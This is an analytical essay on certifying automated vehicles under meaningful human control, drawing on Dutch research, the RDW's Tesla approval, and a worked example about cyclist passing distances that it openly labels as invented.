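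Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. The RDW says it can't always disclose details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, and *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (ETSC, 2026) criticises the member states' committee for meeting in private. Tracking is supposed to be verifiable, but here only the RDW can verify any of it, so a cyclist has to trust the RDW.

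Emails obtained by Reuters make that trust harder to give. Tesla urged the RDW to start testing quickly and disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months' work, and the RDW proposed a less thorough review. The RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. The emails show commercial pressure on the review, but not that its conclusion was wrong.

The system can be admitted throughout the EU only if at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the population, vote for it. Ten countries, now including Finland, have followed the Netherlands in recognising the approval. Together these 11 countries have only about 16% of the EU's population, so the result of the vote, which may come in December, depends on the larger countries.

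### Legal duties beside tracking and tracing

Approval authorities ask mainly about safety. ISO 39003, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization, gives manufacturers voluntary guidance on which ethical questions about safety to consider when they design a vehicle's decision-making. It doesn't prescribe what the vehicle should decide, so a manufacturer could follow it and have its car either wait behind the cyclist or overtake. Its main use for approval would be to give an authority a reason to ask who considered the question and what they concluded.

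The table compares the conditions for meaningful human control with the nearest legal duties. The four tracing requirements come from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci.

| Condition | Nearest legal duty | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking** | | |
| The vehicle responds to the facts | Detect people and objects and respond to them (EU, UN) | How early to slow down for someone who may be out of sight |
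| It responds to the relevant people's reasons | Put human life first and protect people outside (EU, Germany) | How to weigh time, comfort and fear |
| Its behaviour changes when their reasons do | Obey local traffic rules and manage software updates (EU) | Reasons that nobody has turned into a rule |
| Somebody can verify this | Safety case, audit and reports after release (EU, UN) | Checks by anyone other than the authority |
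| **Tracing** | | |
| A person has a role | Technical supervisor (Germany) | Which person answers inside a company |
| That person knows what the system can do | Operating manual and technical documents (EU) | Why the software chose a particular manoeuvre |
| They are able to do what the role demands | Power to deactivate the vehicle (Germany) | Whether they have enough time and information |
| They know that others may hold them responsible | Offences for false or withheld safety information (UK) | Whether engineers see other road users' safety as their own duty |

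## Bringing stakeholders' values into certification

European approval rules protect cyclists' lives but do not specify how much their comfort should count against passengers' time. To settle this, an authority would have to find out what the people affected want, turn their answers into a test and check the result on the road. Dutch research explains in fair detail why this is hard, though mostly from the authority's perspective.

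### What worries the people who certify vehicles

*What are the barriers to responsibly certifying ADS on Dutch roads?* (Anand, 2024) is a master's thesis on what makes it hard for certifiers to anticipate side effects, involve the people affected, respond to new information and question their own assumptions. Anand wrote it at Delft with the RDW, which provided one of his supervisors.

Anand contacted 48 people and interviewed 21. He analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from what people say instead of starting with a hypothesis. He marked 632 quotations, gave them 78 labels and merged these in stages into 27 barriers. Five experts, two of whom he had not interviewed, then spent 90 minutes placing cards for the barriers on a scale of severity and complexity, taking turns to argue against each placement. They placed nine barriers in the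 most severe and complex quarter.

| Barrier | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination between organisations | Nearly all | Approval authorities share the same problems but compete with each other |
| No definition of "safe enough" | 16 | Should software match the average driver or a better one? |
| Rules change more slowly than technology | 16 | Even a fairly simple change to Dutch law takes one to two years |
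| Little engagement with the public | 15 | Cyclists and pedestrians have no channel for their concerns |
| Open norms | 14 | Inspectors read the same requirement differently |
| Monitoring vehicles in use | 13 | Authorities are unsure which data to ask for |
| Testing across operating conditions | 13 | There are too many traffic situations to test them all |
| Too little expertise inside the authority | About half | Manufacturers could swamp inspectors with technical documents |
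| Too little testing in real traffic | 8 | Authorities have to decide without seeing how a system copes with local roads |

The list is a reasonable guide to what worries this group, but the exact positions on the scale mean little. Anand warns that being mentioned by more people doesn't make a barrier more important, yet he used the frequency of mentions to settle the final placements.

The make-up of the group is a bigger limitation. Anand lists 23 participants across the interviews and the card session. Twelve of them worked on vehicle rules, approvals, testing or recalls, and only two worked for product developers. Most of the interviewees complained that cyclists and pedestrians go unheard. But the consultants who were going to speak for vulnerable road users withdrew at the last minute, so the study includes these groups' views only through other people.

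A test inspector told Anand that cyclists won't come forward to report feeling unsafe, but that the manufacturer will have data on them. This advice is practical, but the data can't show whether a cyclist felt unsafe, even if it shows how close the car came.

Anand's findings come from one country, but poor coordination between institutions seems to be a wider problem. De Leo and Miragliotta also found it in *Barriers to autonomous vehicles adoption in Europe* (2026), which combined a literature review with 21 expert interviews. They think earlier research had overlooked it.

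### Values of the authority and values of road users

From the interviews and the RDW's strategy statement, Anand derived three values that he thinks stakeholders share:

- safety, meaning road and traffic safety;
- legal rigour, meaning consistent rules and clear liability;
- sustainability, which here covers public trust and lasting benefits such as convenience and lower costs.

Stakeholders' values conflict in practice. Longer testing gives more confidence in a system's safety but postpones its benefits, and one regulator argued that authorities share responsibility for deaths that a delayed system would have prevented. Settling every question of liability before approval takes years, but approving a system sooner leaves legal gaps that courts have to fill. Consulting large groups of people uses staff and money that the authority could spend on testing.

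Anand shows how such choices can go wrong by comparing two invented strategies. One is quick and cheap but neglects public involvement and full proof of safety. The other is slow and thorough. They get similar overall scores, although they would put very different vehicles on the road. He concludes that an authority should set a minimum for each value, which is similar to setting a risk limit in path planning.

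These conflicts, however, are between the aims of a certification process, not between road users. The three values don't include fairness in how risk is divided, so a system that shifted risk from passengers to cyclists could do well on all three. Calling the values shared also overstates the agreement on them, because they come partly from the RDW's own strategy and nobody has asked cyclists about them.

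### Who interprets an open norm

Requirements such as driving like a competent and careful human suit a technology that changes quickly, because the law doesn't need rewriting whenever the software improves. Anand's participants worried that different people would apply them differently. A test inspector pointed out that one country might certify a system that another would reject. EU countries generally recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply wherever the interpretation is most lenient.

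Open norms also change the inspector's job from measuring a vehicle to judging a manufacturer's argument. Some participants said colleagues were unwilling to learn the new way of working. Anand asks whether open norms are appropriate at all if legal rigour is a fundamental goal.

Translating the norm into a measurable criterion can reduce the ambiguity. *User-centred design for type approval of AD(A)S* (De Goede, Jansen and van Grondelle, 2022) describes how earlier researchers did this for a guideline that a car should communicate changes in its state "timely and effectively". For a lane-change system, the guideline became a requirement to tell the driver within 0.5 seconds that the system has gone on standby because it no longer detects the lane markings. Different inspectors timing this delay would reach the same verdict.

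But someone has to justify the half-second threshold. The right threshold may differ between drivers and situations, and de Goede and colleagues note that testing every combination may be impossible. A sensible compromise might be to state the norm in general terms in law and have the authority publish a numerical interpretation with an expiry date, so that it has to justify the number again as evidence comes in.

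### Assessing drivers and software again

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The paper uses "automated driving system" for level 2 cars too. The participants broadly agreed on the problems but didn't rank them. Calvert also advised on Anand's thesis, so the two studies are not fully independent.

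The experts thought that passing one driving test in a conventional car is weak evidence that somebody can supervise software. They proposed continuous assessment, with regular check-ins or evaluations that change as the software does. For example, if an update lets a car handle roundabouts, its owner might have to complete a short simulator lesson before using the function, and might lose it if she repeatedly responds late to warnings.

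Assessing drivers would test their knowledge and ability, both of which tracing requires, instead of relying on their signatures. But it could also make manufacturers less accountable. If drivers keep failing the assessment, the car may be too difficult for them to use, and retraining them would treat a design fault as a personal one. An authority should therefore look at the failure rate for each model as well as each driver's result.

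In the Netherlands, one body licenses drivers and another, the RDW, approves vehicles. Calvert and Zgonnikov argue that authorities can no longer assess drivers and vehicles independently, because a system that is safe with an attentive driver may be dangerous with a bored one. By the same reasoning, the assessment of a driverless taxi would include its remote staff.

The workshop's other main proposal was a certificate that is updated as the car's software changes. A manufacturer can change a car's behaviour overnight, so that it differs from the car the authority tested. Repeating the full approval for every update would delay urgent repairs, so the authority would need to sort updates by what they could affect. A new map colour needs no test, but a change to how the car predicts cyclists' movements needs a good deal of testing, including of behaviour that the manufacturer didn't mean to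 alter.

*Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023) reviews 14 technical standards. Only seven provide for updating a certified system without repeating the whole certification process, and only one series discusses ethics at length. The paper suggests checking a certificate's validity continuously and letting it depend on context. After an untested update, for example, a car might keep its certificate for motorways but lose it for town centres.

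They would also link the certificate to a reputation score, which would fall when other connected vehicles reported suspicious behaviour. That might expose a hacked car quickly. But bicycles have no transmitters, so the score would mostly reflect how a car treats other connected vehicles, and a car that frightens cyclists could still have an excellent score.

### Auditing the design process

An authority could also examine how the manufacturer designed the vehicle. A study by De Goede, van Grondelle and Jansen, which the Dutch transport ministry commissioned from the road safety institute SWOV, considered an audit of user-centred design, which takes account of the needs and abilities of different users in every phase of development. An auditor might ask whether older drivers tried out the warnings, what confused them, and what the designers changed as a result. The reason for such an audit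 is that nobody yet has complete specifications for safe interaction between a driver and an automated system, so an authority may have to rely on evidence of a careful design process instead.

All seven manufacturers that the researchers interviewed were critical of auditing each product. Some feared losing flexibility, and one warned against "a puppet show for the auditors". Two moderately supported certifying a company periodically. Experts at the RDW, speaking for themselves, found the idea promising but wanted clear criteria.

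The manufacturers have an obvious interest in avoiding another audit, but their demand for evidence is fair, because De Goede and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed rather than showed that user-centred design leads to safer systems. Still, the interviews suggest that something needs checking. Only one company described a fairly strict procedure for involving users, and the interviewees usually called the driver "the customer", which suggests more attention to satisfaction than to safety.

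The word "user" leaves out cyclists. The researchers concentrated on drivers, although the international standard they relied on is about human-centred design, which also considers people who are affected by a product without using it. An auditor applying this broader idea would ask the manufacturer which cyclists it had consulted about overtaking and what it had changed for them. This would hardly add to the cost of the audit.

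### From a value to a rule that software must obey

*Value-sensitive design* is a method for designing a technology from the start to reflect the values of the people it affects. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* proposes combining it with formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property. Designers first work out whom the vehicle affects and what those people value. They then study whether their account fits what people need, and examine what the technology allows. The results of any step can lead them to revisit another.

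A general value becomes a norm and then a requirement. Safety might become the norm that cars leave cyclists enough room, and then the requirement that a car never starts to overtake unless it expects a gap of at least 1.5 metres. To make it possible to prove that a car meets such a requirement, the paper uses a model in which the decision program has goals, beliefs about the road, and intentions that it is carrying out. Engineers could then try to prove that the program never forms the intention to overtake while it believes the gap would be too small.

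A proof of this kind covers every situation in the model, including those a road test would miss because the testers didn't think of them. However, it applies only to the decision program, not the whole vehicle. If the camera misses the cyclist, the program has no belief about her, and the car could hit her without violating the rule. The paper also accepts that the approach's rigid structure excludes software that learns from experience, and therefore many current driving systems. Its main example is a convoy of vehicles following one with a human driver, which is a much simpler task than driving through a city. Formal verification therefore seems most useful for a small safety program that can veto the decisions of more complex software.

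None of this says who should revise a requirement that turns out to be wrong. Elands and colleagues at TNO addressed that question for military AI in 2023 with what they call the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop. As Anand describes it, the scheme has four connected loops:

1. Governance: legal experts, lawmakers and ethicists set rules that reflect society's values.
2. Design: developers build a system that follows them.
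3. Configuration: a team adapts the system to a particular setting and tests it in simulation.
4. Operation: people use the system and collect evidence of how it behaves.

Evidence from operation can change any of the earlier stages. If cars follow the overtaking rule and cyclists are still frightened, the rule is at fault, and rewriting the software to follow it more exactly won't help. Ordinary product monitoring can easily miss such a fault, because it compares a vehicle with its specification.

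The scheme may be harder to run on the road than in an army. A military commander can set the goals of a mission and order changes to the system. On a public street, the manufacturer, fleet operator, city and approval authority each control part of the system, and cyclists have no control over it. The loop would need a rule about who must act on which evidence, and by when.

### The case for certifying meaningful human control

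All these proposals would improve certification, but they don't establish that an authority should require meaningful human control. An argument for that might run as follows:

1. Certifying an automated vehicle imposes risk on people who did not consent to it.
2. A vehicle that imposes such a risk on people must track their reasons.
3. Those reasons can be turned into tests.
4. An authority may legitimately weigh the reasons when they conflict.
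5. Therefore an authority should certify a vehicle only if it is under meaningful human control.

Nobody asks cyclists before approving an automated vehicle, so the premise that approval imposes risk on them without their consent is true. But refusing approval also imposes risk on them without their consent if the vehicle would have been safer than the human driver it replaces. The premise therefore gives cyclists a claim to be considered, but it isn't a reason for or against approval.

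Even a car that almost never hits anyone should track cyclists' serious reasons, though a critic could argue that cyclists are owed only protection. People have reasons that crash figures leave out, such as being able to cycle without fear. Circumstances also change, and a car with an excellent record may not respond when a street becomes a play area. These arguments don't show that a car must respond to everything a cyclist might reasonably prefer.

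Some reasons are much easier to turn into tests than others. An inspector can measure the gap a vehicle leaves when passing a cyclist, and a study can estimate how many cyclists find that gap frightening. But measurement cannot settle whether a passenger's appointment justifies a slightly smaller gap. Someone has to decide that before an authority can test for it. Meaningful human control is no easier to test. Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that it has no universally accepted definition, and that its unclear scope hinders its direct use in policy or legislation.

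An approval authority has the technical expertise and legal mandate to apply the rules, but neither entitles it to decide how to weigh a cyclist's fear against a passenger's time. The authority is also a stakeholder. It wants traffic to be orderly and its own approvals to look sound, it may hope to attract manufacturers, and it charges them for its work, as the RDW's disputed bill to Tesla showed. The experts in the Delft interviews likewise counted a road policymaker as one of three parties.

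This double role is a good reason to divide the work, though it doesn't disqualify the authority, since a public body is supposed to act on the public's reasons. Parliament or a minister could set the priorities, and the authority could test for them. A separate body, such as the Dutch Safety Board, which has already studied crashes involving driver assistance, could review the results.

The four premises concern only tracking, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if they are all true. Meaningful human control also requires tracing, so the argument needs a further premise that people exposed to the risk are owed an answer from someone who understood the vehicle and their own responsibility for it. That premise seems right, and applying it requires interviews with engineers and managers more than driving tests.

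With that addition, the argument supports a narrower and more practical measure than a general certificate of meaningful human control, which would cover more than anyone can currently check. An authority should publish the reasons a vehicle must respond to, test whether it does, and require the manufacturer to name people who can answer for the vehicle's behaviour.

### Certification instead of control

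Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, would replace the idea of meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In her essay on weapons, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she concludes that meaningful human control is "illusory". People who have to make life-and-death decisions under time pressure, with too much information, make mistakes, and she doesn't regard their position as meaningful control. Once some existing weapons are launched, people can't control them in real time.

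She mentions self-driving cars only as an example of a technology where it is unclear whether the human or the machine should be in control, but her argument applies well to a bored supervisor in a level 2 car or a remote assistant with a few seconds to answer. It is better to establish beforehand that a system works than to rely on such a person to intervene when it fails.

Part of the disagreement is over what "control" means. Cummings treats it largely as dividing tasks between a human and a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers and legislators can have control too, so on their view a good certification process would be one way people exercise it.

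Certification still differs from meaningful human control. A certificate can establish that a car performed well enough when tested, but it doesn't ensure that the car will respond when people's reasons change, or that anyone will be able to explain a crash three years later. Certification could cover both if it continued after approval and examined people as well as vehicles. It would then require most of what the Delft theory means by control.

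### One requirement from consultation to revision

The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

A transport ministry wants to replace the requirement to pass cyclists at an "appropriate distance" with something an inspector can measure. It recruits 200 cyclists, including older people, teenagers and parents with cargo bikes. Cars pass them on a closed road at different speeds and distances. Nine out of ten are comfortable with a gap of 1.5 metres at 30 km/h, but at 50 km/h most want 2 metres. The ministry also asks passengers how long they would wait behind a cyclist, and most accept a minute.

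The width of the road creates a conflict. If the cyclist's outer edge is 1 metre from the kerb, a car 2 metres wide needs 4.5 metres of road to leave her a 1.5-metre gap. On a two-way street 5.5 metres wide, the car would extend 1.75 metres over the middle, so oncoming drivers also have a stake.

The minister decides that cars must leave 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 km/h and 2 metres above that. If a car can't do so safely and legally, it must wait, staying at least 10 metres behind the cyclist to avoid pressuring her. The minister publishes the reasons and admits that passengers on narrow streets will sometimes wait much longer than a minute.

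The approval authority then writes and runs a test of 300 passes, on a track and in simulation, with gusts of wind, potholes and low sun. If the car never breaks the limit, the authority can be 95% confident that it would break it in fewer than about 1% of passes like these. To check that the car isn't succeeding by luck, the testers also change the reasons the car should respond to. They ban overtaking bicycles on the same street and see whether the car stops doing it. For tracing, they ask the manufacturer who is responsible for overtaking behaviour, and question that engineer about what the car does when it can no longer detect a cyclist halfway through a pass.

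After approval, every car records its smallest gap in each pass. The first six months look like this:

| Area | Passes | Too close | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One old town with narrow streets | 5,000 | 600 | 12% |
| Everywhere else | 95,000 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Total | 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% |

The overall rate of close passes is below 1%, which would satisfy an authority that looked only at the average, but cyclists in the old town faced a close pass one time in eight. The authority also compares the cars' records with roadside cameras, because a car that misjudges a distance will also record it wrongly. Cyclists can report problems on a website, and many complain about having a car behind them for several minutes, which the test didn't cover.

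These findings require different responses. The authority bans the cars from overtaking cyclists in the old town until the manufacturer has corrected the software, and then repeats the overtaking tests along with a sample of the other tests. The complaints about following go to the minister, because the cars are doing what the rule requires. After consulting cyclists again, the minister raises the required following distance to 20 metres.

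The example also shows the drawbacks of such a framework. Overtaking bicycles is one of dozens of manoeuvres that affect other people, and an authority with too few experts could not repeat this process for each one. It would have to start with those that cause the most harm or the most complaints. A fixed number can also become a target. A car might pass at exactly 1.5 metres even when the rest of the road is free, and the authority would still need the open norm to object.

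It is unclear whether any authority has run such a cycle in full. Several have tried parts of it. The British Law Commissions held consultations, and the RDW approved stricter driver monitoring for Tesla's system after the system was already in use. But neither Anand nor Calvert and Zgonnikov describe an actual case in which cyclists' views determined a test and road data then changed the requirement. Anand recommends that the Dutch authorities begin with supervised trials under relaxed rules, and one of his interviewees suggested limiting the vehicles to 30 km/h at first.
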